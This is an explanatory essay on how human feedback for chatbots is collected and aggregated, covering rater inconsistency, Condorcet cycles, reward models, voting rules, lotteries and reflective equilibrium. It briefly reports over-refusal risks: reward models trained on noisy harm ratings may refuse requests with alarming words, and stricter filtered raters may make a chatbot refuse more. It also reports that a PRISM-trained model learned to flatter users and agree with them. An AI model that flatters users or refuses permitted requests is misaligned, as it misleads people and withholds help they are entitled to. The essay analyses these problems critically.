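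Comparing patients may also be the wrong task. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that it elicits people's views on the means of allocation, when the ends are what matter. They had 26 people from academic communities compare the overall results of two ways of allocating donor hearts. One might lead to 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, for example, but 55 fewer transplants for people from disadvantaged areas. Respondents could also answer "too close to call", so those who were indifferent didn't have to pick at random.

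After about 40 questions, a model of each person's priorities correctly predicted 76% of their answers to ten new questions, or 80% excluding ties. People answered the new questions right after the others, so the study doesn't show whether they would give the same answers a week later.

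## Inconsistent ratings of chatbot replies

Developers who train chatbots rarely ask a person to rate the same reply twice, so, unlike the kidney researchers, they cannot tell a rater with firm preferences from one who would answer differently next week. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers have worked hard on combining ratings but should first have checked whether the ratings reflect preferences. If Ruth gives a reply 80 out of 100 only because she had to put the slider somewhere, the average of her 80 and a neighbour's 40 is not a compromise between two opinions.

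They think most people probably have a stable preference when one reply is plainly better than another. They worry more about judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where people may have no settled view.

### Four kinds of rating

Their tests repeat, reword or reorder an item, or compare it with related ones. Each of the scheme's four categories shows up differently in the results.

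| Category | What points to it | What to do with the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The score changes greatly when the item returns, and the item gives no basis for a preference | Exclude or downweight |
| Constructed preference | The score changes with the wording although the meaning stays the same | Improve the question |
| Measurement artifact | The score changes with the order of the options, or an obvious failure scores well | Fix the task |
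| Genuine preference | The score survives these changes and fits the person's answers to related items | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues call two scores on a 100-point scale inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points. Someone who placed the slider at random twice would produce scores less than 15 points apart about 28% of the time (1 − 0.85²), so one consistent pair is only weak evidence that a person isn't answering at random.

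### Identical replies with different scores

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 AI models. Each person wrote an opening message, saw replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the rater could not see. The top-scoring model then continued the conversation, offering two replies at every turn.

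Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that compares the meaning of texts to find pairs of near-identical messages whose replies the same person had rated. They report 683 such pairs, of which 136 (19.9%) had inconsistent scores. In 44 of these, the message, reply and model were identical, yet the two scores differed by 35 points on average.

The researchers read these 44 cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello". The researchers could think of no preference that would explain these scores, so they classified the case as a non-attitude. Another person rated a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers classified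 this as a constructed preference, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. In one of the measurement artifacts, the model had only repeated the user's message, and the rater scored that reply 47 and 1.

The 19.9% is hard to interpret because the replies differed in 71 of the 136 pairs, and a person can reasonably like one reply more than another. The researchers don't say how many identical replies received consistent scores, so the figure is not a rate of changed answers like those in the kidney studies. An appendix gives 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, but from 43,933 pairs. That larger pool probably includes different models' replies to a single message, since four replies make six pairs and 8,011 opening messages could supply about 48,000 pairs.

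Even some of the 44 identical cases may not be ratings made at different times. One person gave 100 and 50 to the same reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice." Few people would type that sentence word for word in two conversations. More likely, the model produced the same reply twice in one turn and the rater saw both copies side by side. She may then have scored them differently because the task seemed to call for a choice. That would be a fault in the task and wouldn't be evidence about whether her preferences last. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rating on a slider adds some noise to each person's scores.

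The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar messages as non-attitudes. They take this pattern as evidence for their scheme, but they had defined a non-attitude partly by whether the content gave any basis for a preference. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

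### One request in two wordings

For the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 Americans to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered their similarity threshold and found seven pairs of related requests. These gave 673 pairs of scores, of which 240 (35.7%) were inconsistent. In the most extreme case, one person rated two wordings of the same dangerous request 100 and 0.

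However, only three of the seven pairs were supposed to get equal scores. Li and colleagues had used an AI model to write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so similar requests could differ in harm by design. In the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request to be worse than the other. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater gave the worse request a clearly higher score, as the researchers expected a consistent person to do.

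The three remaining pairs are a fairer test. About 29% of their scores differed by more than 15 points, and 16.7% by more than 30. Differences above 30 points were rare (5%) for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives but common (22% and 24%) for the two pairs with technical wording. Some raters may not have known what the technical terms meant. Even then, a chatbot trained on these scores might learn to refuse requests that contain alarming words instead of requests that are dangerous. But three pairs, which one researcher judged to be equivalent, cannot show how common the problem is.

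### Consistent raters and severe raters

Developers could drop the least consistent raters. In PluriHarms this would raise the harm scores, because the less consistent half scored requests about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency rather than averaging out.

This comparison uses a different measure of consistency, based on requests that share a theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

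inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's scores within a theme / variance expected if the same number of requests were drawn at random from all their scores

A low ratio counts as consistent. Suppose two people rate five requests about fraud, from a harmless question to a plan for a scam. One gives all five 100, and the other gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The first person's average is 100, and her scores don't vary within the theme, so her ratio is zero and she counts as perfectly consistent, as long as her scores vary elsewhere. The second has an average of 60 and counts as less consistent, though she may have read the requests more carefully. Scores near the top of the scale produce both a high average and a low variance, so at least part of the 13-point difference could come from the measure itself.

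The effect on verdicts is also smaller than it first appears. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each request was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. They report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of requests. According to their appendix, using only the more consistent half reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half reversed 11. The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of the two, which is 28 verdicts, or 18.7%.

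Some reversals are unsurprising because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many reversals would occur if half the raters were removed at random, so it's unclear how many are related to consistency. They also don't show whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model. A developer who filters by this ratio may mainly be selecting stricter raters, and so training a chatbot that refuses more often.

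Screening people in advance is unlikely to help either. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

### Other repeat tests

Few studies of chatbot replies have asked the same people again after a delay. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one small test, in which ten people compared pairs of replies to their own past questions and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They chose the same reply again 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance, but the researchers used it to justify keeping only the strong preferences for their reward model.

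These people changed their answers more often than the kidney participants did, even on divisive pairs. This may be partly because two competent replies often differ very little. The repeat test also allowed "about the same" as an answer, which counted as a change.

People seem more consistent when they rate something other than their preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two AI replies were, then saw some pairs again in reverse order. Their second rating of a pair was always within one point of the first on a five-point scale. This standard is lenient, since random answers would meet it about half the time, though not every time.

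*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants after two years. When shown what they had originally written about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, but agreeing with one's own words is easier than producing the same answer again. Participants also scored and ranked four conversations they had just had, and the two methods produced the same favourite only 69% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

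Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal which ones they hold firmly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between AI replies, then sometimes presented the rejected reply as their choice and asked them to justify it. They did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised features of the reply they had rejected. Because the swaps came after the choices, the experiment does not show that people would have chosen differently on another day.

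### Better statistics and more data

One objection to Ghafouri and colleagues is that statistical models can already handle unreliable raters, for example by estimating how noisy each person is. They reply that some of these ratings shouldn't be described as noise. A constructed preference contains some information about values if the wording stays fixed, but a non-attitude contains none. They also cite the bias towards leniency, but this is weaker support because of how they measured consistency.

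More fundamentally, a model given one rating per item cannot distinguish Ruth's coin flip from a firm minority opinion. Repeated items would supply the missing information, so better models complement the tests rather than replace them.

Bad ratings can also go unnoticed. Wu trained reward models on comparisons after randomly reversing some of the choices. Reversing 10% of them lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, which a developer would probably overlook. But reversing 16% halved the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected replies. For a larger model, the gap halved at 33%. Reversing the closest comparisons did far more damage than reversing the clear ones, and the kidney studies suggest that people change their answers most on close choices.

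Averages from a large dataset can be reproducible and still contain errors that everyone shares, although others argue that errors cancel out if the dataset is large enough. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertisements in chatbot replies, split its human ratings into random halves and found that their overall preferences agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. But a shared error would appear in both halves. If Tversky and Kahneman had split the students who read about lives saved into two groups, both would probably have preferred the certain programme.

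PRISM provides the best evidence that pooled ratings are useful. Kirk and colleagues trained a model on everyone's ratings and had returning participants compare it with three others without knowing which was which. Participants picked its first reply as their favourite 28.5% of the time, compared with 22% for the same model without the PRISM training. This difference would be hard to explain if the ratings were mostly meaningless.

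The trained model also wrote longer replies, which accounted for much of its advantage, and it flattered people and agreed with them more. Raters rewarded these habits. Averaging therefore preserved qualities that raters responded to but might not endorse on reflection.

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items to check raters' consistency would add $250 to a $5,000 rating job. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, with 20 or more other items between an item and its repeat. Developers could then give inconsistent raters less weight instead of excluding them. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), for instance, participants judge 20 of 1,800 scenarios twice, and the answers of more consistent participants count for more in the combined result.

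Weighting has the same weakness as filtering, because someone who gives every request 100 will pass every repeat test. A developer should also check that a rater scores a question about the weather differently from a request for help with a crime.

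## How reward models and voting rules combine conflicting feedback

Even if developers removed every careless or unstable rating, people's firm preferences would still conflict, and a single chatbot couldn't satisfy all of them.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a friend keeps driving drunk and asks what to do. Reply A advises telling the police, reply B advises confronting the friend, and reply C advises telling the friend's family. People rank the replies in three different orders.

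| Ranking, best first | Share of people |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 35% |
| C, A, B | 25% |

Each ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. A beats B by 65% to 35%, B beats C by 75% to 25%, and C beats A by 60% to 40%. Whichever reply the chatbot gives, a majority would have preferred one of the others.

### Why a reward model puts B first

Although nearly two-thirds of people prefer A to B, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on these preferences gives B the highest score because B has the highest average win rate.

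| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 65% | 40% | 52.5% |
| B | 35% | – | 75% | 55% |
| C | 60% | 25% | – | 42.5% |

Ranking options by their average win rate gives the same order as the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem that a Bradley–Terry model also gives this order if it has unlimited comparisons and can give each reply any score. The proof has three steps when people compare every pair equally often.

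1. Training adjusts A's score until no change would make people's choices more probable. The effect of raising A's score slightly is proportional to (actual share choosing A over B − predicted share) + (actual share choosing A over C − predicted share). At the best fit this sum is zero, so A's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The same holds for B and C.
2. If B has a higher score than A, the model predicts that B beats A more than half the time and that B does better than A against C. B therefore has the higher predicted average.
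3. Since the predicted averages equal the actual ones, the reply with the higher score must also have the higher actual average.

In the example, the best-fitting scores are about 0.13 for B, 0.07 for A and −0.20 for C. These scores imply that 52% of people prefer B to A, when only 35% do. The model matches each option's average win rate but predicts the wrong percentage for all three pairs.

Training can magnify B's tiny lead over A. In an idealised version of RLHF, the chatbot's new probability of giving a reply is proportional to its old probability × exp(k × score), where k is how strongly training favours high scores. If the chatbot originally gave each reply a third of the time, it will give B 65% of the time when k is 10 and about 97% when k is 50.

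*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the order also depends on which pairs people compare. If nobody compares A with C, the model is trained only on A beating B and B beating C, so it ranks A first. If the missing comparison were A with B, it would rank B first, and if it were B with C, it would rank C first.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of replies and train only on the winners. According to Halpern and colleagues, this amounts to Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Here each reply wins one contest, so all three would get the same score.

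Several other voting rules choose A. Plurality does because A has the most first choices. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, C over A, which leaves the ranking A, B, C. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs each pick a different winner. The driverless-car voting system relies on a proof that such rules agree, but the proof doesn't apply here because its model of voters rules out cycles.

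The Borda count can also reject a majority's first choice even when there is no cycle. Suppose two people rank three replies X, Y, Z, and three people rank them Z, X, Y. Three of the five put Z first, but X has the higher average win rate, 70% to Z's 60%. In a simulation of this case, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found that RLHF produced X almost every time.

One can defend X as a compromise because nobody ranks it last. Critics of the Borda count reply that it favours bland options over ones that some people love and others hate. A developer could reasonably choose either approach, but anyone who trains a standard reward model gets something close to the Borda count without having chosen it.

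### When no scores can match the majorities

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that, leaving ties aside, a reward model can capture majority preferences if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They count a model as capturing majority preferences if it always gives the higher score to the reply that most people prefer. The result applies to any reward model, whether or not it uses Bradley–Terry.

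Scores can't fit a majority cycle, just as they couldn't fit Ruth's circular choices. Without a cycle, one can list the replies so that each beats every reply below it, and assign scores in that order.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how likely cycles are by randomly drawing the shares of people who hold each of the six possible rankings of three replies. About 6% of the draws produced a cycle. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives the exact figure for a large population as 1 in 16. Both calculations assume that every division of the population among the six rankings is equally likely.

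As the number of replies grows, a cycle among some of them becomes almost certain. Liu and colleagues proved this for three or more labellers who independently rank all the replies without ties. Their simplest assumption, called impartial culture, is that each labeller is equally likely to hold any ranking. Three labellers can then rank three replies in 216 equally likely combinations, of which 12 produce a cycle, so the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. If they rank 300 replies, these can be divided into 100 separate groups of three, and the chance that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

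People's rankings of real replies are not uniformly random, so Liu and colleagues also used the Luce model, in which some replies are generally more popular. Each reply has a weight. A labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then ranks the remaining replies one at a time in the same way. Cycles still become almost certain if the weights stay within fixed limits.

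This second result is a weaker objection to reward models than it seems. Under the Luce model, the chance that someone prefers one reply to another depends only on the weights of those two replies. In a very large population, majorities would therefore favour whichever reply had the higher weight, so unequal weights could not produce a cycle. The theorem's cycles arise because a fixed number of labellers ranks more and more replies, many of them about equally popular. A reward model that ignored such a cycle might represent the wider population better than the labellers' votes do.

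A cycle among bad replies also does little harm if another reply, called a Condorcet winner, beats all the others. Liu and colleagues proved that Condorcet winners become rare too under the same assumptions. With three labellers, the chance that one exists is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of replies.

### How often real majorities run in circles

Cycles are rare in political elections. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States. But only 74% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service had one. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found a Condorcet winner in 86% of its collection, and in another 8% some option tied at least one head-to-head contest but lost none. That collection includes Formula 1 results and rankings of cities, which provide little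 evidence about moral disagreement.

There is less evidence about chatbots. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) identified three models whose results violated weak stochastic transitivity on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two AI models. One model still beat all the others. People voted on replies to many different requests, so the votes don't show whether preferences among replies to a single request form a cycle. A single example also doesn't show how often such violations occur, and it could be due to chance.

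Larger datasets don't settle the question either. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers in *LFQA-HP-1M*, but they tested AI judges for transitivity, not people. Ghafouri and colleagues counted inconsistent ratings by individual raters, not by majorities. To measure the rate directly, researchers would have to ask many people to compare the same three or more replies to the same message. Until someone does, the near-certainty in Liu and colleagues' theorems shouldn't be taken as an estimate for real feedback.

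### Choosing a reply by lottery

One way to handle a cycle is to choose the winner by lottery. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities chosen so that no other option, or mixture of options, beats it on average. In a cycle of three replies, each reply's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If B beats C by 50 percentage points, C beats A by 20, and A beats B by 30, the lottery gives A 50%, B 20% and C 30%.

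We can check this by comparing the lottery with a rule that always gives the same reply. The table shows how often a random person would prefer the lottery's reply to the fixed one, counting identical replies as half a win.

| Proposed reply | Lottery draws A (50%) | Lottery draws B (20%) | Lottery draws C (30%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 0.50 | 0.2 × 0.35 | 0.3 × 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.5 × 0.65 | 0.2 × 0.50 | 0.3 × 0.25 | 0.50 |
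| C | 0.5 × 0.40 | 0.2 × 0.75 | 0.3 × 0.50 | 0.50 |

The lottery ties with each reply, so it also ties with any mixture of them.

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to training a chatbot. Developers first train a preference model, which takes two replies and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. Unlike a list of scores, this model can represent a cycle. They then train the chatbot against opponents based on its earlier versions, rewarding it when the preference model predicts that people would prefer its replies. They aim for a Nash equilibrium, where no other way of replying would be preferred to the chatbot's more than half the time. If the set of replies is fixed and there is no penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery.

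Liu and colleagues see this as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 51% of people prefer one of two replies, the lottery always picks that reply, and the preference of the other 49% has no effect. Its probabilities also don't match levels of support. In the example, B has more first choices than C but a lower probability. Drawing one person at random and using their favourite would give A 40%, B 35% and C 25%.

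A reward model can also keep scores and add a correction for cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by splitting each preference into a difference in scores and a cyclic part. In the example, B leads A by 0.09 in score, but the cyclic part adds 0.71 in A's favour. A's net lead is 0.62, which the Bradley–Terry curve converts back to the correct 65%. The paper's model scored slightly higher than a standard reward model on a benchmark, by 1.23 percentage points in one case. This doesn't show that people's preferences were cyclic, because a more flexible model can do better for other reasons.

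### Whether a moral question should have a random answer

With the lottery, half of the users with a drunk-driving friend would be told to call the police, and the rest would get different advice. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, since any one answer leaves out part of the debate. They also describe voting rules that pick several replies, which a chatbot could present as a list. A list seems better than a lottery for advice, because every user sees all the options.

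A list does not help when the system has to act. If the assistant could call the police itself and drew lots for each case, it would report one friend and spare another in exactly the same situation, with no relevant reason to give either of them for the difference. Developers could avoid this by drawing once and applying the result to everyone. Each side would still have had a chance of winning, and similar cases would be treated the same way.

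Neither version makes the options acceptable. If one reply in the cycle violates somebody's rights, the lottery may still select it. Many of the people Paulo and colleagues surveyed accepted a random choice between victims of a driverless car, but accepting chance as a way to decide who bears a harm is different from accepting it as a way to decide what is right. A lottery is easier to defend when every option is morally permissible.

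### Paraphrases and unanimous preferences

Chatbots can word the same advice in many ways, and the number of versions can change which advice wins even if nobody's opinion of the advice changes. Suppose the developers add a paraphrase of B, and people split evenly between the two versions. A now has an average win rate of 56.7%, while each version of B has 53.3%, so B loses first place to A. If the developers instead add three paraphrases of A, C comes first with 53%.

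Social choice theorists call near-identical options clones. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group that prefers a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one by 52% to 48%. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately, its supporters may split 26% to 26%, which would let the Indian restaurant win a plurality vote.

Halpern and colleagues describe a way to correct reward models by giving less weight to replies that closely resemble many others. Two versions of B would then count for about as much as one. But someone has to decide which replies count as similar. "Call the police" and "call the police if it happens again" use similar words but give different advice. A maximal lottery doesn't require this decision for exact copies, because they share the original reply's probability, but near-copies can still change the probabilities.

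The Borda result also assumes that the model can score every reply separately. A real reward model has to score replies it has never seen, so it relies on features that replies share. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that relying on shared features can lead a model to score one reply above another even when everyone prefers the other.

As a simplified example, suppose a model can score replies only by multiplying their length by a fixed number. Everyone prefers a 100-word reply to a 110-word version with a pointless extra sentence, and everyone prefers a careful 300-word reply to both. The best fit gives longer replies higher scores because that correctly predicts both comparisons with the 300-word reply. It therefore scores the 110-word reply above the 100-word one, even though everyone prefers the shorter of the two.

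Ge and colleagues' theorem covers models that add up weighted features and a broad family of training methods, including Bradley–Terry. Other researchers have extended it to more complex models. Real reward models use many features besides length, so they need not make such crude mistakes. The theorem proves that a model can overrule a preference that everyone shares, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

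### What a vote reveals about strength of feeling

Pairwise choices also don't show how much people care. Suppose 60% of people would get a benefit of 0.4 from the first of two replies and nothing from the second, while the other 40% would get nothing from the first and 1 from the second. Most people would choose the first reply, but its average benefit is 0.24, compared with 0.40 for the second.

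*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. Each person picks the reply they prefer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in benefit)), where β measures how reliably people choose. If β is 5, the first group picks the reply it prefers 88% of the time and the second group 99% of the time. The first reply wins with about 53% of the votes, although the second would do more good on average.

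Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit a method delivers. Benefits range from 0 to 1. The table gives their results for large β, with and without a limit on how far training may move the chatbot from its original behaviour.

| Method | No limit on change | Limited change |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, and at most a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no bound, depending on how pairs are chosen |
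| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. When β is 5, the limit is about 2.5, so even the best method might deliver only 40% of the achievable benefit. These worst-case results favour Nash learning but don't show that it usually makes people happier. They also assume that one person's benefit can be measured against another's, which is controversial.

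Asking each person for two comparisons can reveal much more about the population than asking for one. In the example, everyone who prefers B to A also prefers B to C. If people instead answered each question at random with the same overall percentages, only 75% of those who chose B over A would choose B over C. These populations would look the same if each person made only one comparison. With two comparisons per person, the developer can tell them apart if it records which answers came from the same person.

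Halpern and colleagues similarly point out that when two replies each get half the votes, everyone may be indifferent, or the population may be split between strong opposing views. They report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of views. A developer could then choose a reply that everyone finds tolerable over one that half the population hates. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite a related result that identifying different types of rater requires rankings of at least three replies, because separate pairwise choices are not enough.

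Collecting several comparisons from each person does not remove the β/2 limit on RLHF and Nash learning, because both methods pool the answers and ignore how each person's answers relate to one another.

### Strategic answers and jokes

People who know how a system will combine their answers may gain by misreporting them. In the example, B wins under the Borda count. Suppose a quarter of the people who rank A, B, C pretend to rank A, C, B. B's average win rate falls to 50%, C's rises to 47.5%, and A wins with 52.5%. If everyone who ranks A, B, C did the same, C would win with 62.5%, even though it is their last choice.

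A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this standard to labellers who misstate their preferences throughout a dataset, and defines a weaker version that allows a small gain from misreporting. Every reasonable voting rule for three or more options sometimes rewards misreporting, although some rules avoid this when answers take a restricted form.

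Taking the median of ratings removes the incentive to exaggerate, as it does for the driverless-car weights. In Conitzer and colleagues' example, one person thinks a reply deserves 3 out of 10 and two others rate it 6. The first person could lower the mean from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median would stay at 6. Chatbot raters usually don't know what others have said, which makes manipulation harder, but Conitzer and colleagues warn against relying on this to prevent it.

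A voting rule receives only the rankings, so it treats C, A, B the same way whether the person who submitted it was sincere or joking. Suppose 22 of the 25 percentage points for this ranking came from people who found it funny to involve the friend's mother. Without them, A would beat both other replies, and there would be no cycle. A developer who saw only the rankings would run a lottery to respect a disagreement that the jokes had created.

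Strategyproof rules don't prevent joke answers, because they only remove the incentive to lie for a better outcome, and a joker doesn't care about the outcome. A median can limit the effect of a few absurd ratings, but it also limits the effect of a few sincere extreme ones. Developers have to screen for jokes before they count votes. Conitzer and colleagues warn that correcting people's answers could become a way to remove inconvenient feedback.

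### Whether to aggregate preferences at all

Conitzer and colleagues' main argument for social choice is that developers already combine conflicting preferences and should do it openly. They also expect consulting a wider range of people to make systems fairer, catch more mistakes and win broader support.

In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the same set of replies, a stated voting rule combines the rankings, and developers train the reward model on the result. With instant runoff, the ranking in the example would become A, B, C. People could then object to instant runoff, whereas few would know that an ordinary reward model had applied something like the Borda count. In another proposal, developers model individual raters, simulate a representative population and combine its predicted ratings. That could correct for an unrepresentative group of raters, but only if the predictions are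 accurate.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to making aggregated preferences the goal of AI alignment. They argue that the answers people give in training may reflect neither their own welfare nor their considered view of what is right. For instance, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle whether it should write them. If most raters fail to notice a demeaning stereotype, even a fair count of their votes will approve it.

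They propose that the people affected by AI systems negotiate norms suited to each system's role, and that the systems follow those norms. Raters' answers would then be evidence about what a good assistant does. This could remove some disagreements. People who disagree about what they would do about a drunk-driving friend might still agree that an assistant should stress the danger, explain options A, B and C, and leave the decision to the user, in which case developers would not need to choose one of the three.

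Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that if negotiation also fails, developers could use norms that people would hypothetically accept, or give each group its own system if that does little harm to others. They expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. But giving each group its own chatbot would not settle whether an assistant should ever call the police, because strangers on the road bear much of the risk from a drunk driver. If the negotiators remained divided among three norms, they would need a way to decide, and a majority vote could again produce a cycle.

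## Reflective equilibrium and whether reflection removes inconsistency

In reflective equilibrium, each person can try to improve their answers first, whereas a voting rule uses the answers as they are. If this works, a specifier has fewer contradictions to deal with before combining the answers. Researchers have tested parts of the idea on professional philosophers and on ordinary people, with different results.

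### Revising in both directions

The philosopher Nelson Goodman first proposed the method to explain what justifies rules of inference. He argued that we should change a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we won't change. As Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, John Rawls later named the method and used it to justify his theory of justice.

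Rawls starts from considered judgments, which a person makes when she is calm, knows the relevant facts and wants to get the answer right. He excludes judgments made in haste or out of self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* notes that considered judgments can be about a single case or a broad rule. The person then looks for principles that would account for her judgments, and she can revise either when they conflict. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, gives an example from Rawls. Majority rule may seem a sound principle, but a majority could vote to restrict freedom of conscience. Rawls kept the judgment that nobody may restrict that freedom, and limited the principle of majority rule.

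Suppose Ruth accepts the principle that an AI assistant should never pass on what a user tells it in confidence. She then considers three cases. A user admits to an affair, and Ruth thinks the assistant shouldn't tell his wife. Another user describes a plan to poison a colleague, and Ruth thinks the assistant should tell the police. A bus driver says he has been having blackouts, and she thinks the assistant shouldn't tell his employer, because he would lose his job. Her verdict on the poisoning plan conflicts with her principle, and she can resolve the conflict in at least two ways.

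| | Start | First end point | Second end point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Never pass on a confidence | Never pass on a confidence | Pass on a confidence if a life is in danger, and otherwise never |
| Affair | Keep secret | Keep secret | Keep secret |
| Poisoning plan | Report | Keep secret | Report |
| Bus driver | Keep secret | Keep secret | Report |

She might reach the first end point by deciding that people who fear being reported will stop confiding in the assistant, so it can't talk them out of anything. She might reach the second by deciding that lives matter more than secrets and noticing that the driver's passengers are in danger too. Both positions are consistent, but they require opposite responses from the assistant to a planned murder.

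Ruth could also keep all three verdicts by making an exception only for users who intend to kill someone. In narrow reflective equilibrium, which only adjusts judgments and principles to fit each other, she could stop there. The philosopher Norman Daniels developed the wide form, which adds background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. He wanted these theories to have support that doesn't depend on the moral judgments they are used to test. Ruth would then have to ask, for example, how often an assistant would mistake a dark joke or the plot of a crime novel for a real plan. If false alarms were common, she would have a reason to reconsider any principle that has the assistant call the police.

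### A formula for the adjustments

Critics have complained that the method is too vague to apply. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) responded in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* with a model that a computer can run. In the model, a person's position consists of her commitments, which are the statements she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. The position gets a score:

score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

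The weights a, s and f add up to 1. Beisbart and colleagues set them at 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 in their main examples. Each of the three parts has its own formula and can be at most 1.

- **Account** is 1 − (mismatch / number of statements)². The mismatch goes up by 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for everything the theory implies that the person hasn't accepted.
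- **Systematicity** is 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of statements the theory implies)². A single principle scores 1, and extra principles lower the score less if the theory has many implications.
- **Faithfulness** is 1 − (starting commitments abandoned / number of statements)². Adding new commitments doesn't lower it.

In the first and third formulas, a statement and its denial count as one toward the number of statements. The person then adjusts her position in steps.

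1. She keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest score.
2. She keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest score.
3. She repeats both steps until neither changes anything. If two options tie, she picks one at random, unless one of them is the option she already holds.

Ruth's example has five statements, the two principles in the table and the three verdicts. She starts out committed to four of them, the first principle and all three verdicts. In step 1 she picks "never pass on a confidence" because it fits three of those commitments, while the other principle fits only two. In step 2 she gives up her verdict on the poisoner, and after that nothing changes. Account and systematicity are both 1. She has abandoned one starting commitment, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/5)², or 0.96, and her total is 0.996. To reach the second end point, she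 would have had to abandon both the first principle and her verdict on the driver, for a total of 0.984.

But if Ruth had started with the three verdicts and no principle, both end points would score 0.996. The model would pick one at random, and that pick would determine whether the assistant reports a planned murder.

The result also depends on the weights. If we swap the weights for account and faithfulness, Ruth keeps both her verdict on the poisoner and the principle that contradicts it, and the process stops with her still inconsistent. Some philosophers object that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights, but they leave open how to set them.

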